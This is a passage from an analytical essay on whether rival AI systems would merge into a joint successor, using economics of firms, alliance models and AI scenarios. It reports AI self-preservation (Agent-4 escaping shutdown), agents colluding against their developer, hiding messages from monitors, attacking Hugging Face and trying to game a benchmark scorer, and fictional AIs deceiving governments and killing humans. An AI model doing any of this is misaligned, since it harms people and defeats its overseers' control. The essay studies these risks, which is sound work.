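Firms offer a far larger sample of mergers than states do, and Dai began with them. His choice between trading and merging comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets work well. Coase answered that using a market has costs, now called transaction costs, such as finding a supplier, negotiating a price and writing a contract. Inside a firm, a manager can give instructions instead. But organising gets harder as a firm grows, so a firm should stop expanding once doing another task itself would cost more than buying it.

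Oliver Williamson later explained that dealings are most likely to move inside a firm when one party has to invest in something that is worth much less to anyone else. Suppose a supplier can build a plant for 60 to make parts that are worth 100 to one carmaker. They agree on a price of 80, so each expects to gain 20. Once the plant is built, the carmaker refuses to pay 80. The supplier could get only 10 by selling the plant for scrap, so a deal is worth 90 more to the pair than no deal. If they split this gain equally, the supplier receives 10 plus 45, or 55, which is less than the plant cost. A supplier that foresees this won't build the plant, so the pair loses the 40 of value it would have created.

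Economists call this hold-up, and it is much like the extortion that Rector's vulnerable states fear. A long-term contract could prevent it if courts could enforce every detail. Otherwise, the carmaker can buy the supplier and build the plant itself. The standard example is General Motors, which took full control of the car-body maker Fisher Body in 1926, though Coase argued in 2000 that Fisher had never held General Motors up.

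Buying the supplier has a drawback too. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that no contract can cover everything, and that ownership is the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. A purchase transfers that right from the seller to the buyer. Suppose the supplier's founder could find a method that saves 15, but finding it would take effort she values at 8. If she owns the plant and sells at a fixed price, she keeps the whole 15, so she looks for the method. If the carmaker owns the plant and she can bargain for only half the saving, she doesn't look for it, because the 7.5 she would get is less than the 8 her effort is worth to her.

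Dai hoped AIs could avoid this kind of agency cost. But Grossman and Hart's point about control would still apply to AIs, because the successor also decides everything that A and B forgot to settle.

### How corporate mergers turn out

On average, mergers seem to create a little value, and the sellers get most of it. Gregor Andrade, Mark Mitchell and Erik Stafford (2001) studied 3,688 American mergers between 1973 and 1998. In the three days around the announcement, the combined value of the two companies rose by about 1.8%. The target's shares rose by 16%, while the buyer's fell by 0.7%.

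Some mergers did far worse than the average. Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz (2005) found that shareholders of American buyers lost $240 billion around acquisition announcements between 1998 and 2001, or 12 cents for every dollar the buyers spent. A few very large deals accounted for the loss, and without them the buyers' shareholders would have gained.

These studies measure what investors expected, which isn't always what happened later. Steven Kaplan and Michael Weisbach (1992) found that by the end of 1989, buyers had disposed of almost 44% of the companies they had acquired in large deals completed between 1971 and 1982. Where the outcome was clear enough to judge, they counted between a third and a half of the disposals as failures. None of the three studies compares a merger with the contract that the same two firms could have signed, so they can't settle Dai's choice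 between trading and merging.

In 1998 the carmakers Daimler and Chrysler announced a merger of equals worth about $36 billion. Within two years, Daimler's chief executive told a newspaper that he had always meant Chrysler to be a division. In 2007 DaimlerChrysler sold 80% of Chrysler for $7.4 billion. Chrysler's managers had relied on the merger being described as one of equals, much as the Ba'ath had relied on Nasser's sympathy, and neither group had kept enough control to enforce what it expected.

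### What the old members leave behind

All these mergers put the members under a common authority, but the people below it stayed much as they were. Scots still lived in Scotland and wanted much the same things the day after the union as the day before. Syrian officers and Chrysler's engineers and dealers also wanted much the same things after their mergers. Merging parliaments by treaty doesn't merge citizens' loyalties. Where the members also keep their own governments, those governments and the common one compete for power. Bednar (2004) identifies this opportunistic shifting of authority as the threat peculiar to federations.

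If A and B really shut down, nothing in an AI merger corresponds to the Syrian army. Factories and chips have no loyalty to their former owner, and a successor with one goal has no parts that want something else. This is the best reason to expect an AI merger to be more stable than a union of states, but it is theoretical and depends on a complete handover. A hidden copy of B with a few factories would be in a position rather like South Carolina's. The software that B wrote to run its factories might be too, if it is capable enough to have its own goals and the successor keeps using it.

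The successor's design also matters. One of Ngo's coalitions, in which representatives of A and B vote and bargain, would deliberately preserve the factions. It would resemble the United States of 1787 more than the agent Dai had in mind, and a shift in the balance between its members could cause the same kind of trouble.

Factions also helped by defending the terms of these unions. Scottish lawyers and churchgoers gave Parliament a reason to respect the guarantees of 1707, and Syria could leave when its allies had misjudged Nasser. A company can also sell a bad acquisition. After a complete handover, nobody would be left to defend the terms or undo the merger for A or B.

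## Does a merger end abandonment, cheating and rivalry after victory?

Neither A nor B could undo a complete handover, so they should want one only if an alliance would serve them badly. An alliance can fail even when victory is certain and both sides would gain from it.

Suppose A and B together can beat C and win 100 units, but neither can beat C alone, and staying neutral is worth 35 to each. An even split after victory would give each of them 50, so both should want to fight C. But suppose victory also leaves A with an 80% chance of beating B in a war that reduces each side's payoff by 10 and gives the winner all 100 units. A would then expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from attacking B, and B would expect 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Since A can expect more from attacking than from an even split, B should not believe A's promise to split evenly. B can expect at most 30 from the alliance, so it stays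 neutral, and A gets 35 instead of the 50 it would have accepted.

A merger removes the obstacle. Before the war, A and B build a successor that will divide the winnings equally between their goals, and they hand everything over to it. After victory there is no A to threaten B, and each goal gets 50. They have to merge before the war, because if they waited until they had beaten C, A would already have its 80% chance when they negotiated, and B would again get at most 30.

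This result depends on many assumptions. Victory over C is certain, the 100 units are what remains after subtracting the resources used in the war, both agents have linear utilities, and both know the odds of a later fight and the losses it would cause. Nobody can enforce the allies' split, A can't compensate B in advance for its help, and breaking its promise doesn't hurt A in later dealings. The successor fights C as well as two allies would, the handover is complete and leaves neither side exposed, and the successor sticks to the equal division. C does nothing while A and B build the successor.

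### What allies can do without merging

Paying B in advance would not keep it in the war. If A paid B 20 before the war and they split the winnings 70/30 afterwards, each would end up with 50. But once B had the 20, it would still get 30 more for fighting and 35 more for staying out, so it would keep the money and stay out. To prevent this, A would have to pay in instalments as B's forces did their share of the fighting.

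The allies could also plan the war so that B comes out stronger, perhaps by letting B occupy the best defensive ground. If A's chance of beating B were only 75%, the most A could demand would be 65, and B would get as much from the alliance as from neutrality. If A's chance were 60%, an even split would hold.

A and B could also leave C fairly strong. Suppose C would take back 30 of the 100 units if A and B fought each other. A would then expect 0.8 × 70 − 10 = 46 units from attacking B, less than the 50 it gets from an even split.

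There is some evidence of rivalry after victory among states. According to *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, at least two members later fought each other in 12 of the 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815. Shifts in power within a coalition made such wars more likely, but only when the defeated side was not too powerful. Twelve out of 26 is a high rate, although former partners can go to war over something other than the spoils. Members of the other 14 coalitions stayed at peace with each other without merging.

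Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, recreated the problem in an experiment with 282 people in Munich. Two allies and an opponent spent tokens to improve their chances of winning a prize of 450 tokens, worth €10. If the allies won, they could split the prize or fight over it in a second contest, and one ally's decision to fight was nearly always enough to start one. Splitting was more profitable in theory, since a fight was worth 112.5 tokens to each ally, compared with 225 from an even split and 135 from the smaller share of a 70/30 split.

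Unequal shares nevertheless led to more fights, because some players who would have received 30% preferred to fight at a loss. Allies spent an average of 165 tokens each in these contests, which left them with about 60. They also put less effort into beating the opponent when they expected trouble afterwards. In one version, the allies publicly declared their intentions before the war. Most said they would split the prize peacefully, but fights were no less likely.

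A and B wouldn't give up 135 tokens for 60 out of resentment, so the extra fights are better evidence about people than about expected-utility maximisers. The loss of effort is more relevant, since it only requires an ally to expect less from victory. B's decision to stay neutral in the model is an extreme case of this loss of effort.

### Abandonment before the handover

After the handover, neither A nor B can desert the other, because the successor controls everything they had. It also has no reason to hold back, as allies do when each hopes the other will make the effort. In the Munich experiment, the two allies should in theory spend a total of 50 tokens against the opponent's 100 and win one time in three, because each ally pays for its own effort but gets only half the prize. A single player in their place would keep the whole prize, so it would spend 112.5 tokens, the opponent would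 spend the same, and each would win half the time.

*Brothers in Arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath) found much less free-riding among allies than the theory predicts, although their solidarity could fade quickly once the outside enemy was gone. States can also get some of the benefit without merging. Morey (2018) finds that wartime coalitions since 1816 did better when their members gave up more control to a central command. This evidence is only suggestive, because states that already trust each other may be both more willing to share a command and better at fighting together.

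Entrapment survives in a different form. The successor might fight a war that mainly serves A's goal and risk all the factories B contributed, if the expected gain in the weighted sum is large enough. Unlike a reluctant ally, B can't refuse to take part.

The danger of abandonment is greatest before the handover, when C has a strong incentive to break up the talks. B would get 50 from the merger, but 35 + 20 = 55 if C gives it 20 to stay out. A can respond by offering B a larger share, but no more than 65, because A would get 35 by staying neutral. C can therefore outbid A by giving B slightly more than 30, and it still keeps almost 70 of the units it would otherwise lose.

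C also faces a commitment problem, since B could take the money and merge anyway. C would do better to pay B a little each month for as long as B remains separate. But this gives B a reason to keep negotiating with A without ever finishing.

A could demand that B prove its loyalty before going further, for example by attacking C first. Stalin did something similar in 1950, when he offered Mao to invest substantially in their alliance if China fought hard in Korea. Attacking first would make it hard for B to change sides later, but it would also weaken B and leave it in serious trouble if A then backed out.

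### When is the risk of cheating too high?

If A and B merge, they have to deal with cheating only once, while building the joint successor, but the victim of a successful cheat loses much more than a betrayed ally would.

Let M be what B's goal gets from an honest merger, R what it gets from B's best alternative, and L what it gets if A has cheated. If B has finished its inspection, found nothing wrong, and still thinks there is a probability q that A has cheated, it expects (1 − q)M + qL from the merger. B should refuse if

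q > (M − R)/(M − L).

In the model, an honest merger gives B 50 and the alliance gives it at most 30. If a successful cheat leaves B with nothing, B should prefer the alliance when q is above 20/50, or 40%. But B's better alternative is neutrality, which lowers the limit to 30%. B also has to hand over whatever it already owns. If that is another 50 units, which B would keep in an alliance or if it stayed neutral, the limits are half as high:

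| B's alternative to merging | Winnings or payoff without a merger | Highest acceptable q if only the winnings are at risk | Highest acceptable q if B also hands over 50 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alliance in which A can demand 70 | 30 | 40% | 20% |
| Neutrality | 35 | 30% | 15% |
| Reliable alliance with an even split and policing costs of 5 | 45 | 10% | 5% |

The better B's alternative to a merger, the less risk B should accept, so B has little reason to risk merging if its alliance already works reasonably well.

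The last row is for an alliance in which nobody cheats. Suppose A is as likely to cheat in the alliance as in the merger, with probability q, but B would find out, leave, and keep 20 of its winnings. The alliance is then worth 45(1 − q) + 20q, and B should prefer it to the merger when q is above 20%. If B has another 50 units to lose, the threshold falls to about 7%, because B would take its own factories with it when it left the alliance.

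q depends partly on how tempting cheating is for A. Suppose a successful cheat gives A all 100 units, while getting caught only cancels the merger and leaves A with 35. If the inspection misses a cheat with probability m, A expects 100m + 35(1 − m) from cheating and 50 from honesty, so A does better by cheating when m is above 15/65, or about 23%. If each side also hands over 50 units of its own, A gets 200 from a successful cheat, 85 from a failed one and 100 from honesty, and the threshold falls to about 13%. For comparison, the best tool in the AuditBench experiments missed a planted behaviour in 42% of runs. A and B could probably do better, but they would need a much lower miss rate before a clean inspection was good evidence of honesty.

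B might ask for an exit clause, under which the successor would rebuild B from a saved copy and return its assets if the merger went wrong. A flawed successor might ignore the clause. If the clause did work, an easier exit would make the merger more like an alliance, because B could threaten to leave whenever it wanted a larger share, and a revived B could leave in the middle of the war.

### Will the successor keep its goal?

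If both handovers are complete and no hidden copy survives, A and B can't become rivals after they beat C. But the deal still depends on the successor, which may rewrite its own code thousands of times as it improves itself.

The successor would probably keep the agreed goal, because it would judge any proposed new version of itself by its present goal, and a version that ignored B would usually do worse. In the example of C's territory, with equal weights, ten paperclips and ten thumbtacks score 10, while 14 paperclips and no thumbtacks score only 7. However, the successor also has to be able to tell what the new version would do.

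*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, including in their goals, which then do the same. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action serves its goal, and it wants to build a more capable agent that follows the same rule. It can't predict everything the new agent will do, so it has to trust that whatever the new agent proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent proof system of the relevant kind can't prove that everything it proves is true. In the simplest version of this setup, the agent can therefore approve only a successor with a weaker proof system, which can in turn approve only a still weaker one.

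Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around this obstacle, but they left open how agents that reason with probabilities should decide whether to modify themselves. In the discussion of the paper, Yudkowsky explained that he wanted proofs in order to avoid adding a new, independent risk of catastrophe with every modification, not to guarantee absolute safety. For example, if each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of corrupting the goal, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites. Ordinary testing could easily miss a risk that small.

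Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning in the same way. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to prove some results about agents that follow updateless decision theory, which Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. This would suit a successor that has to honour an old bet after one side has lost.

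In one version of the theory, an agent chooses its response to every possible observation in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues show that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its success depends only on how it behaves, not on how it thinks. But no realistic agent could do the whole calculation. Their most informative theorem about agents that decide one case at a time assumes that each modification changes only one response. It also assumes that the agent can estimate the value of its future choices about as accurately as if it already knew them. Demski and colleagues describe their results as sketches and admit that the restrictions are severe.

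These theorems suggest that an agent could have a stable goal, but they are very weak evidence that a successor built from neural networks would have one. They also concern whether an agent would want to change itself, but an agent with no such wish could still damage its goal by accident during further training.

### Copies and hard cases

A successor that runs factories across a large territory will probably consist of many copies, and copies with the same goal can still fail to cooperate. In an example from Demski and colleagues, someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self is more than 2/3 likely to press red, it does better to press red too, so it can end up with $5 instead of $10. Choosing both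 responses together avoids this mistake.

Copies could also temporarily have different goals, because under Critch's rule the successor's weights depend on what it has observed. Suppose the earlier event, to which A gave a probability of 0.9 and B 0.3, happens in the north, but an independent event of the same kind does not happen in the south. Starting from equal weights, the northern copy now gives A's goal a weight of 0.75, while the southern copy gives it 0.125. Once they share their observations, both should use 0.3. If C cuts the connection between them, they will keep pursuing different mixtures of the two goals, although this conflict is much smaller than one between A and B.

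A more ordinary problem is that the successor could keep its goal word for word but apply it in a way its makers never intended. Suppose A and B forgot to say how large a paperclip must be, and the successor finds that it can make ten miniature paperclips from the wire in a normal one. It then stops making thumbtacks in the south, as with the earlier invention that raised paperclip output there, but this time A may not even want the miniature paperclips.

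A and B could tell the successor beforehand to do whatever they would have agreed to in such cases. It would then need accurate models of both, and in a difficult case it might have to simulate a negotiation between them. The simulated A and B would have many of the old reasons to bluff and exaggerate. They couldn't start a war, though, and the successor could inspect everything they knew.

### C's chance to strike first

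So far C has only offered bribes, but it could also attack before the merger is complete. *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation* (Benson and Smith, 2021) models this problem for ordinary alliances. An alliance takes time to put into effect, so its target can attack before the balance of power shifts. The allies may be able to prevent this by making concessions in the meantime.

Applied to a merger, the model has the two sides divide benefits worth 1 each year. C can secure an average of w a year by fighting now, but only w′ once the merger is complete. The merger has a probability r of being ready each year, and C gives next year δ times the weight of this year. Even if A and B let C have everything until then, C will wait only if

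(1 − δ)(1 − w) ≥ δr(w − w′).

The left side is what C gains from a year of full concessions, and the right side is what it expects to lose if the merger succeeds the next year. With δ at 0.9, w at 0.5 and w′ at 0.3, A and B can appease C only if r is at most 28%. If w′ is 0.1, the limit falls to 14%.

A very fast merger is also fairly safe, because C may not get the chance to attack. If r is 90%, C would like to attack but has only a 10% chance of being able to before the merger is ready. The most dangerous speed is just above the limit, where C can't be bought off and will probably have time to act. This complicates the handover, because small, slow transfers protect A and B from each other but can give C more time. The model also assumes that C can see the attempt, but two AIs might be able to hide it.

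Preventive wars against alliances seem to be rare. Benson and Smith found little evidence of any between 1817 and 2007. In 1990, the Soviet Union accepted a united Germany in NATO after receiving substantial loans, a limit on NATO troops and a timetable for withdrawing its own. But in 1954 China attacked Quemoy and other islands held by the Chinese Nationalists, which many scholars regard as a failed attempt to block their alliance with the United States. Benson and Smith put more emphasis on the danger in a summary of their published paper, *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation* (2022), and include some of NATO's expansions among the cases where the mechanism was present.

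States can often limit an alliance enough to make it tolerable to an enemy. A merger that exists to take all of C's territory leaves much less room for compromise. But A and B could build a limit on conquest into the successor and let C watch them build it. If C could verify the limit, it would have a better guarantee than any treaty with two separate rivals.

### Latecomers

Other outsiders may resist the successor together, but they would then have the problems that A and B merged to escape. *Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos, 2026) analyses a coalition led by a great power whose members don't know how much a war would hurt each of the others. Each member may leave the fighting to the others or doubt that they will fight. Strengthening the leading power improves deterrence but also encourages its partners to contribute less. The outsiders might therefore do better to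 merge too, which would leave two large successors facing each other.

An outsider could also ask to join. Whether a latecomer gets worse terms depends on how strength turns into victory. Suppose A, B and D each own a third of everything, a war would destroy 20%, and the parties use Nash's bargaining solution. If all three merge at once, each goal gets a third. If A and B merge first, D has to bargain with a successor twice its size. If D's chance of winning a war is also a third, it expects 0.27 from a war, and half of the 0.2 saved by peace raises its share to 0.37. A and B then get about 0.32 each, less than if all three had merged at once, because Nash's solution now treats them as one party instead of two.

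But a successor with twice D's resources may be more than twice as likely to win. If the chances of victory follow the squares of the two sides' resources, D has a one-in-five chance. Its share falls to 0.26, and A and B get 0.37 each. With these numbers, D does worse by arriving late whenever its chance of winning is below about 29%. D also has to inspect a more powerful partner that doesn't need to hurry. A and B could bind the successor from the start to give later entrants shares in proportion to the resources they bring. This would give outsiders less reason to resist, but A and B would give up the better terms they could otherwise demand.

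## Would AI systems choose a merger over other deals, and where would that leave humans?

Instead of merging, A and B could settle their conflict by dividing what they have, building a machine to police a treaty, or drawing lots for which of them survives. Two detailed attempts to work out which deal AI systems would choose are fictional forecasts of how AI might develop. They are useful for seeing what each deal requires, but are evidence only of what their writers find plausible.

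### Two versions of Consensus-1

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story with two endings, and an AI called Consensus-1 has a different role in each.

In the first ending, the American company OpenBrain races ahead with Agent-5, an AI whose goals aren't the ones its developers intended. The Chinese company DeepCent has an AI with the same problem and somewhat different goals. Each AI persuades its own side that the other country is building terrifying weapons, so both countries arm. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace in which they will together design Consensus-1, an AI that will replace them both. The two governments think Consensus-1 wants America and China to flourish, and they replace the old AIs on their chips with it under international monitoring. But it pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons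 because humans are in the way of its factories.

This is a merger in Dai's sense. The human monitors can check which program the chips run, but not what goals it has.

In the second ending, OpenBrain slows down and eventually builds Safer-4, which does share its developers' goals. DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, secretly offers Safer-4 a deal in which Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space, because its side is stronger, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest and betrays China. Here Consensus-1 mainly enforces the treaty. Safer-4 and its later versions keep working for the Americans, so Consensus-1 is more like a court with its own army than a merged agent. The story ends with a bloodless coup in China, a world government that the US obviously controls, and humans settling the solar system.

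Both endings assume that the AIs know how to give a new system the goal they want. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that this is impossible today, but argue that anyone who could align a superintelligence to a written specification could also align it to a treaty. They expect replacing the old AIs to be harder, but argue that it could still be safe. If one side defects when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as everything the other side has.

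Suppose each side has 100 units of computing power and strength depends only on computing power. A side that defects at the 30% stage has 70 units against 130. At 10% it has 90 against 110, so even a small transfer leaves a defector weaker. This is safer than the handover in which A's factories couldn't defend anyone while they changed hands, because here the transferred assets are used to defend the deal. The method works less well between unequal sides. Kokotajlo and colleagues give OpenBrain about five times DeepCent's computing power at one point in the second ending. With 500 units against 100, OpenBrain's side could defect and still be stronger until 40% of its chips ran Consensus-1.

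Either side could keep hidden copies in a secret data centre, but most of that side's own infrastructure would then be used to search for it. The whole argument fails if one side has put a back door in Consensus-1.

### The "corporate merger" of Agent-4 and Deep-1

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) instead starts with OpenBrain facing close American rivals. OpenBrain's misaligned AI, Agent-4, expects to be shut down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. DeepCent gives the copy to its own AI, Deep-1, to study. Deep-1 is also misaligned, and the two AIs form "something akin to a 'corporate merger'", in which hundreds of thousands of copies of both work together throughout DeepCent.

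But neither AI shuts down, and they build no successor to take over their assets. Within weeks DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4, but Agent-4 escapes to computers elsewhere and continues as a separate agent. The arrangement is a close alliance. The scenario's author explains that each AI wants to cooperate while it is useful and defect once it can seize power alone. They never defect because that chance never comes.

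By December 2027 this kind of dependence can't sustain a wider deal. Elara-3, an American AI that does share its developers' goals, could soon become powerful enough to defeat Agent-4 and Deep-2 (an improved Deep-1), but those two might find a decisive weapon first. The three AIs agree to give 50% of space to Deep-2, 25% to Agent-4, and 25% to Elara-3 on behalf of the United States and its allies. They then design another Consensus-1 to enforce the division, along with a public arms control treaty.

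Verification is much more disruptive in this story. The AIs need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. Meanwhile, governments switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new AI. They also have to hope that hidden computers make up less than 5% of the total. The deal holds, and humans lose three-quarters of space. Even the AIs that designed Consensus-1 aren't entirely confident that it has the goals they tried to give it.

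The author tried other endings, including one without Consensus-1, and ran into problems with them. That might suggest rival AIs would tend to end up with a jointly built enforcer. But the author says the idea came from *AI 2027*, so the two scenarios shouldn't count as independent forecasts. The author also thinks the treaty could plausibly have collapsed, and says the version in which it holds was easier to work out.

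### What each deal needs

| Deal | What the AIs must build | What stops a party from breaking it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Division of resources | Nothing new | Defences that make an attack cost more than it gains |
| Treaty with a joint enforcer | An agent that follows written terms | The enforcer can overpower any party |
| Elimination lottery | A fair draw and a way to delete every copy of the loser | Both give up the means to fight before the draw |
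| Merger | An agent with a combined goal | Both transfer everything and shut down |

A simple division takes the fewest resources. In the example of C's territory, giving A the north and B the south produced ten paperclips and ten thumbtacks, the same as a merger did. Division works especially well when the parties want different things, as in the second ending of *AI 2027*, where DeepCent-2 hardly cares what happens to Earth. But it lasts only while nobody can gain by attacking, and AIs that improve quickly could change that within months.

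Adding an enforcer solves this if the enforcer works. For neural networks, an enforcer may also be easier to build than a merged successor. It can enforce a term like "half of space", which is fairly easy to write down, without understanding goals like Agent-4's, which Kokotajlo and colleagues describe as "a complicated kludgy mess". But the original AIs survive and can keep looking for loopholes and trying to outgrow the enforcer, so the treaty in the 2026 scenario includes a speed limit on AI development. A flawed enforcer would also be about as dangerous as a flawed successor, because it has to be strong enough to defeat everyone.

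The lottery that Gatlen prefers doesn't require creating a new mind. In his example, Agent-5 has a 40% chance of winning a fight and DeepCent's AI has a 10% chance. Instead of fighting, they agree to a lottery that gives Agent-5 an 80% chance of winning and DeepCent's AI a 20% chance.

Other odds are also possible. Agent-5 should accept any lottery that gives it more than a 40% chance, and DeepCent's AI any that gives it more than 10%, so they could settle on any odds between 40/60 and 90/10. If each AI cares only about whether it takes control, Nash's solution divides the extra 50 percentage points equally, giving them 65% and 35%. The AIs would therefore have to bargain over a lottery too. A lottery can also waste resources. If A and B drew lots for C's territory with even odds, the winner would make 14 of its favourite item and the loser none, an average of seven each instead of ten.

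The greater difficulty is getting the loser to comply. If DeepCent's AI lost the draw, it would have no chance of taking control by complying but a 10% chance by fighting. If Agent-5 lost, fighting would give it a 40% chance. Each would rather fight than accept deletion, so the lottery would not prevent a conflict without enforcement. Both would have to give up the means to resist before the draw, and something would have to hold those means in the meantime.

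Gatlen points out that designing and checking a successor could also make human overseers suspicious or give somebody else time to build a more capable AI. Designing and checking an enforcer carries the same risks. For systems like today's neural networks, whose goals nobody can write down, a treaty with an enforcer seems better than a merger. A merger's main advantage is that no original party remains to look for loopholes, which matters most if the agents expect to keep getting more capable.

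### Would cheap coordination arrive suddenly?

Dai expects AIs to coordinate much more easily than humans can. The researcher Matthew Barnett agrees that some eventually will, but doesn't think they will start out that way. He thinks the ability to coordinate will grow gradually, at different rates in different AIs, and won't follow automatically from greater intelligence. If so, power should also concentrate gradually, so people would see the harm before it became extreme and could pull back. Barnett also expects humans to hand over control of the world when AIs coordinate only modestly better than humans do, so a perfectly united coalition of AIs would be a problem for whoever is in charge later.

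An immediate reply was that AIs could still come to act as one agent if their ability to coordinate grew gradually, and that the weakness of current systems is little evidence about later ones. This is true, but it doesn't address Barnett's point about having time to react.

A better answer is that gradual progress can have sudden effects. In the previous section's model, A does better by cheating whenever an inspection would miss a cheat more than about 13% of the time. If AIs slowly improve their inspections and the miss rate falls from 20% to 10%, merging goes from foolish to sensible as the rate passes that threshold, with no dramatic advance in technology. Barnett could reply that AIs would try smaller deals first and that different pairs would reach the threshold at different times, both of which would give some warning.

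People also have to be able to see the warning and act on it. In the first ending of *AI 2027*, the Agent-5 collective does a century's worth of thinking in six months, and the AIs hide their cooperation from everyone. Even if people see the warning, a company or country that pulls back alone may fall behind its rivals.

### Coordination without conflicting goals

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents coordinated against their developer's wishes. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate sent over 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face,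 a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often delegated parts to others. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had taken on work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents also developed rules for working together, with commands such as "HOLD" and "VETO".

But these agents had much less to disagree about than A and B. They all ran on OpenAI's models. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and those agents all wanted a general way to fool the scorer. If one found it, the others could use it too, so they had no winnings to divide and no weights to negotiate. Also, no agent handed over its assets and shut down. The incident is good evidence that agents from one developer can divide up work and follow a leader, but weak evidence that a paperclip AI and a staple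 AI would trust each other with everything they own.

The agents' willingness to take risks for each other is more relevant. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an agent that wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own task. Most allies would do less. But an agent trained the same way as the rest of the group may not sharply distinguish its own success from theirs, and failing a task is a small loss compared with giving up its goals.

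The details are also somewhat uncertain. Wijk and colleagues had so much data that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. One of the models they relied on, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the incident, and they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

A closer test of the merger proposal would use models from different developers, give them conflicting goals and assets worth keeping, and let them cheat. The price-haggling experiments described earlier gave the two sides conflicting goals, but each model bargained with a copy of itself.

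The incident bears more directly on Barnett's argument. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that OpenAI's agents were already leaving notes for one another during training in May, through a shared store of software packages. OpenAI took the compromised store offline and rebuilt it in early July. On 8 July the agents began hiding messages in folder names, and their message board was soon running again. Coordination grew gradually, as Barnett expects, and OpenAI responded, but its first response failed within days. OpenAI later pulled back in the way Barnett has in mind, by slowing some of its research and strengthening its monitoring, but this came after the attack.

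### Would merged AIs need the law?

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai draws two consequences for humans. The first concerns Robin Hanson's hope that humans could live comfortably on their savings in a world of far more capable robots. Hanson compares humans in that world to people choosing a country to retire in, who have few skills to offer and so mostly want a country that respects their property. He thinks humans could have that security if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects humans, so he wants today's legal institutions to survive into the age of AI.

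Dai replies that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use law to keep the peace among themselves. If so, trying to preserve our laws for this purpose would probably be futile.

Suppose humans own 10 units of resources, and an AI would use up 4 units of its own to take them by force. If several AIs rely on the same property law, the thief might also lose 8 units in trade because the others would no longer trust it. It would then lose 12 units to gain 10, so it leaves the humans alone. After all the AIs have merged, the successor has nobody left to trade with, so it would lose only 4 units to gain the same 10.

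This supports Dai, but it also exposes a separate weakness in Hanson's hope, which is that the other AIs might not care what happens to humans. They could stop trading with an AI that robs its equals but keep trading with one that robs only humans, in which case human property wouldn't be safe even if AIs never merged. Barnett is more optimistic. He argues that law, compromise and trade emerge fairly reliably among agents with different values and unequal power, because even a powerful agent usually loses less through them than through war. This argument is strongest while humans can still inflict heavy losses in a war.

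Dai's conclusion also depends on how far merging goes. If two or more large successors remain, they would still need some kind of law between them, but they would write it themselves. For example, the treaty in the second ending of *AI 2027* is binding law between two AIs, and one of its secret terms betrays the Chinese government. After a merger, humans would depend for protection on the successor's goal including their interests. At least one of the merging AIs would have to care about humans and have enough bargaining power to give their interests meaningful weight in that goal.

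### Could a corrigible AI merge?

Dai's second consequence concerns corrigible AIs, which let humans shut them down or change how they work. If any successor that a corrigible AI helps build must also be corrigible, it seems to Dai that the AI couldn't merge with one that isn't corrigible, or isn't corrigible in the same way. He considers the ability to coordinate an important part of an AI's competitiveness, so a safety method that removes that ability could leave safe AIs weaker than unsafe ones.

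Suppose A is corrigible and B isn't. This seems to make the merger less attractive to B, but not "impossible". If humans keep the power to change the successor, they might use it and leave B's goal with nothing. B can treat this risk like the risk that A has cheated. With the previous section's numbers, B could accept a risk of up to 30%, or 15% if it also had its own 50 units to lose. A could also offer B a larger share to make up for the risk.

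Two corrigible AIs that answer to different people would also need a rule for who can correct or shut down their successor. If Washington and Beijing can each shut it down alone, either can threaten to do so to get better terms. If both have to agree, either can block the correction of a fault that benefits it.

Humans could also give permission. In both scenarios with a treaty enforcer, the aligned American AI reports the secret negotiations to the White House, which accepts the deal. In the second ending of *AI 2027*, Consensus-1's duty to enforce the treaty overrides any later order or attempt to retrain it. This is a more realistic version of Dai's worry. The corrigible AI can take part, but only after its overseers agree to build something they can't correct, and they may agree because the alternative is war.

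### Humans as a party to the deal

Humans couldn't merge in the full sense. They have no utility function to hand over, they wouldn't shut down, and they would have to judge a successor designed by systems much more capable than they are. An AI could represent them, as Elara-3 does, but in that scenario humans get a poor result given how strong their side is. Agent-4 and Deep-2 get 75% of space, even though they put their chance of taking over at only 10% shortly before the negotiations.

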